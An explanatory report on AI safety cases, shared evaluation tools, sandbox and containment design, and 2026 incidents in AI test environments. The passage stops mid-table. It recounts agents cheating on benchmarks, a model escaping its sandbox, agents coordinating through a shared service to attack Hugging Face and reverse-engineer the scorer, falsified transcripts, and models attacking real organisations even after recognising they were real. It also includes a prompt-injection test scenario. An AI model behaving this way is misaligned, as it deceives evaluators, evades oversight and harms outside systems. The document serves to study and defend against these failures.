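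Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the equipment was safe. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his public statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). But Feakins and colleagues list the ministry among the authorities that reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

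Feakins and colleagues see a risk of similar "paper safety" in AI. They argue that developers of the most advanced models have borrowed the form of a safety case but mostly use it to justify releasing a finished model. Aircraft engineers justify calling a plane safe by pointing to years of design decisions made to reduce the danger, as well as to tests in which it didn't crash. A comparable AI case would explain how the developer chose the training data and methods, and would continue until the model was withdrawn. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning templates into fixed rules, but they support reusable patterns and hope to develop some for language models.

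### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has started to apply safety cases earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. A safety case would have to argue that these safeguards work.

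Asking for the argument before training continues partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases come too late. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the September guidelines also address some of the Nimrod failures. Someone from another team has to look for flaws in the case and write a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI should immediately begin a plan to pause all affected training. That would turn the template's commitment to respond to new risks into a specific procedure.

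The procedure still depends on people using it even when this conflicts with their employer's commercial interests. OpenAI writes the case, chooses the dissenter and employs the reviewers. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. These assessors could test the evidence behind a safety case as well as read the argument.

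OpenAI will also have a strong incentive to reuse its own work, since consecutive training runs have much in common. Reusing the questions from the last safety case would save time at little risk, but reusing the answers would be dangerous because a sandbox that contained the last model may not contain a more capable one. A reviewer could ask the team to mark every answer carried over from the previous run and explain why it is still true, and could assign the dissent report to someone who did not write the last one.

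## Which test tools and methods do institutes share?

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. According to AISI, every team that attempted serious evaluation until recently built the supporting infrastructure from scratch. Government institutes now share software and written methods, and the US standards institute NIST offers a testing service that keeps the test questions secret.

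### A small test in Inspect

Inspect is a toolkit for testing language models, which AISI made open-source in May 2024. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model copies medicines correctly into discharge letters. In Inspect, the test would have these parts:

| Part | What it does | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Combines the test cases, the solver and the scorer | 200 invented patient records, each with the correct prescription |
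| Solver | Gets an answer from the model, in one step or many | Adds the hospital's instructions, sends the record and collects the letter |
| Scorer | Compares the answer with the target | Looks for the correct prescription in the letter |
| Log | Records what happened | Stores the settings and every prompt, letter and score |

In one record, a doctor has stopped the patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, and prescribed another, apixaban. The target is "apixaban 5 mg twice daily". The model writes "apixaban 5 mg, morning and evening", which is correct, but a scorer that looks for the exact phrase marks it wrong. The same scorer would pass a letter that contained the phrase and also told the patient to keep taking warfarin, although taking both drugs could cause serious bleeding.

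The hospital could replace this scorer with a second language model that marks each letter against written criteria, without changing the records or the solver. A different hospital could use its own records with the same solver and scorer. In tests of agents, the solver can let the model use tools over many steps, and plugins run the model's commands in a sandbox.

### What a log lets others check

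Suppose the exact-phrase scorer passes 170 of the 200 letters, or 85%. A reviewer at another hospital reads the log and finds that 24 of the 30 failures were correct but worded differently, while four of the passes included a drug that the doctor had stopped. The corrected score is 190 out of 200, or 95%. The reviewer can rescore the letters without access to the model, because Inspect can apply a new scorer to stored answers.

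Rerunning the test is harder because the reviewer needs the same code, records, model version and settings, and even then may get different answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the international network of government institutes (NAAIMES), notes that a model's answers can vary even when testers set its randomness to zero. Companies that host the same model may also run it differently, and some versions are less capable. A log is therefore often the best evidence of what happened, if the testers share all their final runs and not only the favourable ones.

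Researchers can also read logs to find misleading scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total. The researchers used language models to help search the logs and found agents looking for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task. An answer found that way would count as a success in the final score.

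A low score can be misleading too. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examined why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of computer tasks. In Transluce's rerun, the newer model scored 11.4 percentage points lower. It ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older model, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored seven points higher. Those tasks may suit the newer model better, so this doesn't prove that it would win without a limit. Transluce makes Docent, the tool it used, but gave readers a way to replicate the analysis.

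### Who uses Inspect

There is better evidence of use for Inspect than for the catalogues of assurance techniques. AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the code, and that a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. AISI chose these examples for its own announcement, but they are stronger evidence than praise would be, because replacing working software takes a lot of work.

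The same announcement, on 18 June 2026, introduced AISI's Engineering Playbook, which covers the equipment and procedures that Inspect needs around it. The playbook has five layers:

- **Evaluate:** the framework for writing and running tests.
- **Isolate:** containment that matches the risk of the work.
- **Connect:** a managed route to the companies that supply models, so that an organisation can audit its researchers' calls and control costs.
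- **Run:** the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- **Scale:** the means to host the largest downloadable models on supercomputers.

AISI says others could use the five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI", or adopt just one. A hospital with a few hundred test letters would probably need only the first layer and perhaps the third. Organisations using the playbook would need their own staff to run the other layers, and AISI has open-sourced the code only where it could.

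### Reading a transcript of 13 million tokens

People can read the logs of 200 short letters in a few days, but a long agent run can take much longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) examines a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The run generated 13 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours.

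Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, turns an Inspect log into a report with a timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded events, such as messages from the human operator or the moments when software condensed the agent's earlier work to free up memory. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing, based on categories the evaluator defined beforehand. A reviewer can click from a label to the part of the transcript it describes.

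In this run, the labels showed the agent mostly doing operational work and writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. Pilditch and colleagues consider such a period arguably necessary for good science. The brief had already given the agent its research question, which may partly explain the result. One run also can't show how the agent usually works.

The labels may also be wrong. Evaluators can have one model label a run several times, or have several models label it separately, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that the labels can agree and still be wrong. Checking them takes a human expert. Sub-agents, the helpers to which the main agent delegated work, generated 89% of the tokens, but Transect's built-in scanner classifies each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did.

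An evaluator also has to choose the judge model, the categories and the length of transcript to label at a time. Different reasonable choices might produce different findings. Transect stores the settings and the judges' decisions so that others can inspect them. Its users can also rename the categories without changing the definitions, and check whether the judge labels the transcript differently. If it does, it was probably responding to the names.

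### Testing agents in nine languages

Institutes that share software still have to decide what counts as safe behaviour. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links institutes in nine countries and the European Union, faced this problem when they tested agents together. AISI announced the exercise in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cyberattacks. The exercise was mainly meant to find problems with the testing methods, so the report doesn't name the models.

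The fraud and leaks strand used 158 tasks, half for each risk, in English and eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two models acted as agents: a large closed model and a smaller one with downloadable weights. Another such pair judged the results, and people then checked the judgements. The tasks fell into three groups:

| Situation | Example | Safe response | Score for refusing the task |
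|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | Refuse | Pass |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file contains a malicious instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money away | Ignore the instruction | Fail |
| The user's request is harmless but carries a hidden risk | Post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password | Leave out the password, or ask | Fail |

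The same refusal can therefore pass or fail, depending on the user's intention. A judge has to work out that intention, which Seah and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective. In the third group, an agent also fails if it can't operate the tools, so an agent that posts nothing for that reason gets the same mark as one that publishes the password.

The pass rate has a similar weakness. It divides passes by all tasks, including those that nobody could assess because of a technical failure. If an agent passed 100 of the 158 tasks, failed 38 and had technical failures on 20, its pass rate would be 63%, or 72% with the technical failures left out. A reader who wants to know how safe the agent is needs both figures.

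The people checking the judges could see the judges' verdicts. This probably saved time, but it may have made the people more likely to agree, which would make the judges look more reliable than they were. The smaller judge had to assess work in all nine languages, although its developer says it supports only English.

Public tests for agents were also scarce. Organisers had to turn some questions written for chatbots into instructions, for example by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". They wrote simulated tools, which protected real people and accounts but made the test less realistic. In some of the original datasets, a language model had simulated the tools, and its responses varied from run to run. The organisers rewrote those tools by hand so that agents working in different languages would face the same conditions. Translating the tools was harder than translating the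 tasks, because programmers in different countries have different conventions about which parts of code to leave in English.

The cyber strand included separate analyses of changes to the prompt and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers that agents worked on. Either could change a score even if the model stayed the same.

### The network's first guidance

In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, which NAAIMES wrote for third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. In the process it describes, evaluators first define what the test should measure, because the score is otherwise hard to interpret. They then look for a suitable benchmark, read some of its questions and check whether the best models already score too highly for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

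Next, the evaluator tries to get a representative performance from the model, for instance by rewording unclear instructions. NAAIMES calls tuning a test on the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions. If the errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one prompt will score 98% or more by luck.

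NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The final score is then less precise because it rests on fewer questions. If the hospital kept 50 of its 200 records for the end, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight points, compared with about four if it used all 200. NAAIMES says the percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few questions and little need for tuning could reasonably keep more for the final test.

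The rest of the guidance covers running the test and looking for errors. It advises evaluators to start with a small run, keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final. They should also compare a sample of automatic marks with human ones, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or noticed it was being tested. If a score differs greatly from the developer's, they should check whether their copy of the model is faulty.

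This is sound advice for a test like the hospital's, but the document leaves out much of what institutes now worry about, including how to build new tests, interpret results, attack safeguards and handle the special problems of agents. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In February, AISI reported that the network agreed evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but that there was no settled way to do so.

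The guidance also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, gives advice on designing, running and reporting such tests. It distinguishes a user who wants harmful information from one whose innocent question carries a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A model that refused both would avoid some harm but could leave the second user to guess. Anthropic also says that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. This is useful for buyers to remember when they read any developer's safety claims.

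AISI wants to extend shared practice from testing to development. Its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that AI progress has overtaken several ways of managing risk, and that some risks now appear while developers are still building a model. The institute plans to work out better practices with developers and others. These would be voluntary but could later inform formal standards.

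### NIST's hidden tests

Anyone can download Inspect and its ready-made tests. For the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), developers instead submit their models to NIST, which tests them on unseen data. NIST (2026) published a plan for AITE on 24 July. Organisations with unpublished data can supply a dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models do the task. Developers find out how their models compare with others, and NIST publishes the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

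NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which give the model images and text and ask for a text answer:

| Subject | Purpose | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Help to control tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 |
| Human genome | Help to check differences between a person's DNA and a reference | 10,000 |
| Public safety | Recognise emergencies in images | 3,000 |

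AITE could help with the shortage of test data that most participants in Singapore's pilot reported. A hospital that can't publish its records might still let NIST use them, if privacy law allowed it. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. But NIST will accept very few new tests in the first of four phases, and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add.

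Its results are also narrow. NIST warns that a model's performance on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. The first three tests measure how well models do a job, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the service as focused on safety. A good score on the genome test would not show that a model refuses dangerous requests.

### Open tests leak, and hidden tests are hard to check

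Once someone publishes a test, its questions can end up in models' training data. If a model has memorised a fraction *c* of the questions and gets a fraction *a* of the others right, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. For example, a model that would score 60% on new questions scores 72% if it has memorised 30% of the test. A buyer who sees only the 72% can't tell that some of it comes from memory.

This can happen without the developer realising. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it had wrongly claimed to train only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, when it had also trained on the public test questions. But the scores it reported came from a partly private set that it had not used in training.

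Agents can also find answers during the test. For its later model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a check of BrowseComp, a test of web research, had flagged 11 unintended solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Cheating can be more common than this. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

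Hiding the questions prevents most of this, but it also hides mistakes in the test. Nobody outside the hospital could have corrected the medicine test's score from 85% to 95% without seeing the letters and the targets. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) argues for openness because private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. Logs create the same dilemma, because a complete log contains the questions and often the answers.

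The scores on a hidden test can also reveal a little about it. A developer that submits 20 versions of a model and advertises the best one benefits from luck, as does the tester who tries 20 prompts. Larger tests reduce this effect, and limiting submissions would too.

Canada's AI safety institute proposes, in AISI's summary, that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold details, such as questions about chemical weapons, that could help someone misuse a model or train it on the answers. This is easier for some tests than for others. The hospital could publish its scorer, its instructions and 20 sample records, and keep the other 180 private but let an outside reviewer inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. It could also write a few new records each year and compare a model's scores on the old and new ones. A large gap would suggest that the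 old records had leaked.

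## How is a secure environment for testing language models built?

The hospital's 180 private patient records are one of four things that a test environment has to protect:

| What needs protection | From whom or what | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Outside systems | The model | An agent changes files on a real company's website |
| The evaluator's own systems | The model | An agent deletes another team's results |
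| The model | Thieves | Someone copies its weights, the numbers that training produced |
| Test data | The model, its developer and the public | An agent finds the answers, or the questions end up in training data |

Besides keeping intruders out, which is the main job of ordinary computer security, a test environment has to limit what gets out, because the evaluator is running commands chosen by a model whose behaviour it doesn't yet know. An evaluator can avoid storing the weights by leaving the model on the developer's servers and sending it requests, but the other three problems remain wherever the model runs.

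### One command, from request to result

Suppose the company behind the discharge-letter assistant wants to know whether a coding agent can repair the program that copies doses into letters. It gives the agent a copy of the program, some invented patient records and a tool for running commands. The agent decides to run the program's automatic checks, and its request passes through seven layers:

1. **Model server:** The model receives the conversation so far and replies with text, including a request to run the checks. It can't run anything itself.
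2. **Test harness:** The software in charge of the test, such as Inspect, reads the request and sends the command to the sandbox.
3. **Sandbox:** The command runs on the copied program and the invented records. Inspect gives each test case its own sandbox, so a file damaged in one case doesn't affect the others.
4. **Network rules:** The checks need a code library, so the program tries to download it. The connection succeeds only if the library's site is on an approved list.
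5. **Log:** The harness records the command and its result, then sends the result to the model, which chooses its next step.
6. **Monitor:** Software reads the agent's actions during the run and looks for any that fall outside the task, such as an attempt to contact the hospital's live system.
7. **Human operator:** A person investigates alerts, decides on unusual requests and can stop the run.

The harness needs a credential to use the model, but the credential can stay outside the sandbox. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how Hawk, the platform METR built on Inspect, does this. A trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the calls to the model with a short-lived token, and the agent never has access to the developer's key. METR also recommends keeping hidden tests in a separate container with no network connection. The company could keep a second set of checks there to catch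 repairs that pass only the checks the agent has seen.

Some tools run partly or entirely outside the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, describes a file-listing tool whose own code runs in the harness, while only the listing command runs in the sandbox. So a programmer who adds a tool has to explicitly send its risky operations to the sandbox. Web search often runs on the model developer's servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk tests that aren't meant to assess it.

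Human approval, the last layer, can't cover every command. If 100 runs each request a command every 30 seconds, that makes 12,000 requests an hour. A person who takes 20 seconds per request could check 180 an hour, so the company would need 67 people. If only one request in 200 needed approval, one person could check them all in 20 minutes of each hour. Cybersecurity Dive reports that joint guidance from government agencies reserves human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", such as opening a network connection to the outside.

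### AISI's sandboxing toolkit

AISI released a set of sandboxing tools for Inspect in August 2025. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that existing options were too limited. For example, some could run Python code safely but didn't let the agent use the internet or a file system, which many realistic tasks require.

In AISI's design, the model and the harness stay outside the sandbox and send commands into it, so nothing happens inside unless Inspect starts it. An evaluator can also change the sandbox without changing the model, for instance to repeat a test with tighter limits. AISI acknowledged that agents might in future try to attack the harness from inside the sandbox, and said it was considering defences.

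The toolkit comes with a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. It considers three kinds separately:

| Kind of isolation | What it limits | Question for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code | Does it need to run any command, or only to edit files? |
| Host | Its ability to affect the machine that runs the sandbox | What else is on that machine? |
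| Network | Its contact with other systems, including the internet | Which sites does it need, if any? |

Separating them is useful because a test may need strict limits on one and looser limits on another. An agent that summarises web pages needs the internet but may not need to run code. An agent that attacks a simulated network may not need the internet, but it has to run code, so the host needs strong protection.

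The three plugins provide different environments. The Docker Compose plugin, the easiest to start with, runs a few containers, which are isolated spaces that share the host machine's kernel (the core of its operating system). The Kubernetes plugin runs containers across a group of machines, starting or stopping containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin, for high-risk tests, uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own kernels. Code that takes control of a shared kernel can control everything running on it, so a separate kernel gives the host more protection.

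AISI intended the protocol to help a senior person responsible for the risk and a technical lead choose settings case by case. For the coding agent, they could ask what the agent's worst plausible action would be under each kind of isolation, and tighten any setting where the answer was unacceptable. They should repeat this when the model changes, because a sandbox that suited last year's model may not suit a more capable one. In 2025 AISI's main concern was still that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already running some tests of whether they could escape from a sandbox.

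AISI had used the whole toolkit itself and helped METR, Apollo Research and the US centre, then called CAISI, to adopt the plugins. Their adoption shows that other evaluators found the tools usable, but not how well the tools contain an agent that is trying to escape.

### Safe defaults

METR defines two levels, "standard" and "strict", and recommends strict for every test that can run under it. At both levels, a sandbox starts with no internet access.

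Strict removes special privileges from the containers and puts a stronger boundary between the sandbox and the host's kernel, either by running a substitute kernel as an ordinary program or by giving the sandbox a small virtual machine. It also lets the person running the test control internet access, overriding the task author's settings. This is useful when evaluators borrow ready-made tests, whose authors may have asked for more access than the evaluators want to give.

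Hawk does not start a test if it can't apply one of the strict controls. This is inconvenient, but if the test ran with less protection, an evaluator might believe that a control was working when it wasn't.

Inspect also has a safe default, but it is easier to override by mistake. The Docker configuration that Inspect generates turns off the sandbox's network. If a team writes its own configuration, that file replaces the whole default, and Docker normally allows outbound internet access. A team that only wanted to give the agent more memory could therefore connect it to the internet. AISI tells users to include the network setting in their own file. Teams can also catch the mistake by starting one sandbox before the real test and checking that it can't reach an outside site.

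Some tests can't use every control. For example, none of METR's stronger boundaries works with a graphics processor, so an agent that needs one to train small models has to run in an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating for the weaker isolation by cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using a dedicated machine.

### The Australian guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, a guide for evaluators, on 12 November 2026. The guide covers tests of cyber capability and of AI for cyber defence. It concentrates on agents with access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, and on models with some safeguards reduced or turned off. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use. ASD wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise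 tests, which suggests that the agency sees containment as a management decision as well as a technical one.

ASD uses the term "testing harness" more broadly than Inspect's documentation does, covering monitoring, working procedures and supporting infrastructure as well. A security officer who asks whether "the harness" is safe may therefore be asking about nearly the whole test environment, while an engineer may answer only about the software that passes commands to the sandbox.

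The first of ASD's key actions is threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For the coding agent, a threat model might begin like this:

| What the agent has | Possible misuse | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for running commands | Damages another test's files | A separate sandbox for each test case |
| A password for a test database | Reads records that have nothing to do with the task | A password that opens only the invented records |
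| Access to a library site | Sends data out of the test | Downloads only, from named sites |

When METR restricts agents to named sites, its usual strict set-up lets them copy code from the main code-sharing sites but not upload any. However, METR warns that restricting the type of request doesn't control everything a request can carry. The surest way to stop an agent from leaking confidential records is to keep those records out of the sandbox.

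The second action is to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. A credential that leaks at a random point in its lifetime stays valid for half that lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year credential and 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. A short lifetime won't help much if the agent can do serious damage in a few minutes, so each credential should also give access to as little as possible.

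ASD also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown and ensure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. The same 100 runs could issue 12,000 more commands during a shutdown that takes an hour, compared with 1,000 during one that takes five minutes. A rehearsal can reveal that the only person with the right password is on holiday, or that stopping the harness leaves programs running in the sandbox. Hawk has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that removes it immediately. Immediate removal limits the damage but could destroy evidence, so evaluators should keep logs elsewhere. For its most isolated sandboxes, METR can send the host machine's logs to separate storage, where they remain after the machine is gone.

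The fourth action is to fix weaknesses and use the lessons from incidents and evaluations in later tests. Someone has to be responsible for this, because the team that ran a test may already be busy with the next model.

ASD cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It is worth telling an agent in the prompt not to contact anyone outside the test, because it may not otherwise know where the task ends. But a prompt works only if the model understands and follows it, which may be what evaluators are testing. Evaluators also often switch off built-in safeguards to measure a model's full ability. Anthropic describes the alternative as supervising what an agent can do instead of what it does. After agents in one of its own tests took harmful action on the live internet in July 2026, AISI similarly wrote in its *Incident Report* that good containment shouldn't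 depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

No single control is reliable enough to secure a test environment. ASD (2026) recommends overlapping layers of security for AI agents. Suppose three controls each miss one harmful action in ten. If their failures are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. But one mistake in a configuration file could disable all three if they all depend on it. An evaluator should therefore count how many separate mistakes it would take for an agent to do harm, which may be fewer than the number of controls.

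### What is public about MITRE's environment

MITRE has published little about how SIREN, its secure environment for language models, is built. MITRE's August 2024 overview doesn't describe SIREN's network rules, monitoring or how operators stop a run. MITRE may have good controls that it prefers not to publish, but other labs can't copy them or judge whether they would contain a capable agent.

The overview lists three computing resources available to the lab: a virtualised cluster for building and running AI, a second cluster for large computing jobs, and the Federal AI Sandbox. The sandbox is better documented than the two clusters. According to MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it opened in Ashburn, Virginia, in late 2024. It houses the H100 chips available to the lab and nine petabytes of storage, and is open to all of MITRE's federal sponsors. Agencies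 can use it to train and evaluate models on controlled unclassified information, the category of sensitive material that NIST also uses for its hidden tests.

MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox is a shared facility where agencies can experiment, not a sandbox in Inspect's sense. Its approval for sensitive information is evidence that it protects an agency's data. The approval doesn't show that the facility would stop an AI agent from damaging outside systems, which requires different controls.

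Unlike AISI's toolkit, MITRE's lab includes a web-based test harness that measures how people work with an AI system. Staff can synchronise it with the lab's two observation rooms. This would suit the discharge-letter assistant, because staff could plant wrong doses in the drafts and record how often tired doctors noticed them, which they could not learn by testing an isolated agent without users.

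### Three tests compared

The company might run three tests with very different requirements. In the first, a model drafts 200 letters from invented records. In the second, the coding agent repairs the program that copies doses. In the third, an agent looks for weaknesses in a simulated hospital network.

| Layer | Question-and-answer test | Coding agent | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thing to protect | Test data | The evaluator's systems and the hidden checks | Outside systems |
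| Tools | None | Running commands, editing files | Running commands, security software |
| Sandbox | None | A container with a stronger boundary | Virtual machines |
| Network | None | None, or downloads from named sites | The simulated network only, unless someone justifies more |
| Credentials | Held by the harness | The same, plus a short-lived password for the test database | The same, plus invented accounts in the simulated network |
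| Monitoring | Someone reads the log afterwards | Automatic alerts | Live monitoring, with an operator on duty |

The first test needs no sandbox because the model only writes text and nothing executes that text. Hawk allows this at its standard level. The company should still turn off web search because the model might look up the answers. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every record in the test, which is a good reason to use made-up records.

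Extra layers make the other two tests safer but have costs:

| Layer | Realism | Staff | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The agent may not work as it would in real use | Little extra work | Little effect |
| Stronger sandbox | Some software won't run | Engineers to set it up and maintain it | Some tasks take longer |
| Network rules | No live documentation or downloads | Someone has to find out what the task needs | Preparation takes longer |
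| Live monitoring | Little effect, if the agent can't see it | Someone to investigate alerts | Actions may have to wait for a record or a check |
| Human approval | Interruptions, and hints from the reviewer's decisions | The most | The slowest |

METR has measured one of these slowdowns. In its most closely watched sandboxes, every program has to wait for the system to record that it is starting. A simple loop started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 in the same kind of virtual machine without the wait. A task that starts 20,000 programs one after another would take nearly ten minutes instead of 49 seconds. But with 64 loops running at once there was no difference, so the slowdown depends heavily on the task.

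Such delays can also distort the results. If the coding agent has 15 minutes for the repair and the sandbox uses 10 of them, the model may score low on a task it could have finished. The evaluator should measure the sandbox's speed first and adjust the time limit.

Cyber tests are harder to make realistic. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved beyond capture-the-flag exercises, which typically used a few Linux containers that were all visible to one another. A real company's network also has Windows computers, firewalls, staff watching for intruders and many machines of no use to an attacker. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks designed to resemble the systems it worries about.

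AISI put many virtual machines on its own powerful servers. If it had added firewalls to its existing containers instead, it would still have had trouble running Windows or realistic monitoring. The stronger isolation of the virtual machines made the test both safer and more realistic. This setup gave AISI detailed control of the network and let it install software with known weaknesses fairly safely.

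Building the range required expertise above all. Ghanem thinks good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are "busy defending the actual systems that look like this". Evaluators often have only a short time with a model before its release, so they need to build a range well in advance. A small lab that can't do this might borrow a range or leave cyber tests to a specialist, since a crude imitation could be unrealistic and unsafe.

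An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, for example by deliberately doing badly. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers asked an agent to find out what it could about its sandbox. It identified AISI by name, inferred a staff member's full name and concluded that it was in an evaluation. AISI warns that removing every identifying detail may not prevent this, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

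Evaluators can reduce this problem by filling the sandbox with believable invented material. For the coding agent, this could include old versions of the program, unfinished notes from colleagues and a few unrelated files. Someone has to write this material and check that it contains no real patient's details.

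## What went wrong in test environments in 2026?

In 2026, models from at least three developers broke into real systems, mostly during tests of cyber capability. Several agents mistook real companies for part of the test, the reverse of evaluators' worry that agents will notice they are being tested. Others recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on.

An early sign of trouble came in April, when Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had left a sandbox and reached the internet. Anthropic had told the model to try to escape, so this was partly a useful test result, but the model also reached systems that Anthropic hadn't meant to make accessible.

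### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the second week of July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well agents can exploit specified flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw didn't allow an attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, then began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they shared a service with agents in other sandboxes and used it as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

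Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks without doing the exercise. They didn't submit these answers, because they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained improperly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check they were worried about.

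*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agents compromised four outside services in total. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. Reviewers use transcripts to check whether a score is genuine, so even small changes matter. An evaluator can guard against this by comparing the transcript with a separate record of what the machines did.

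METR's figures are good evidence of how many agents cooperated, but weaker evidence of why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says its text notes any redaction important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine the breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's remedies.

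### Irregular's misconfigured tests

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

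All six took place in test environments built by Irregular, the security company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The six runs made up three incidents:

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose domain had the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason |
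| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library, where 15 real systems ran it, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Kept reasoning that everything was simulated |
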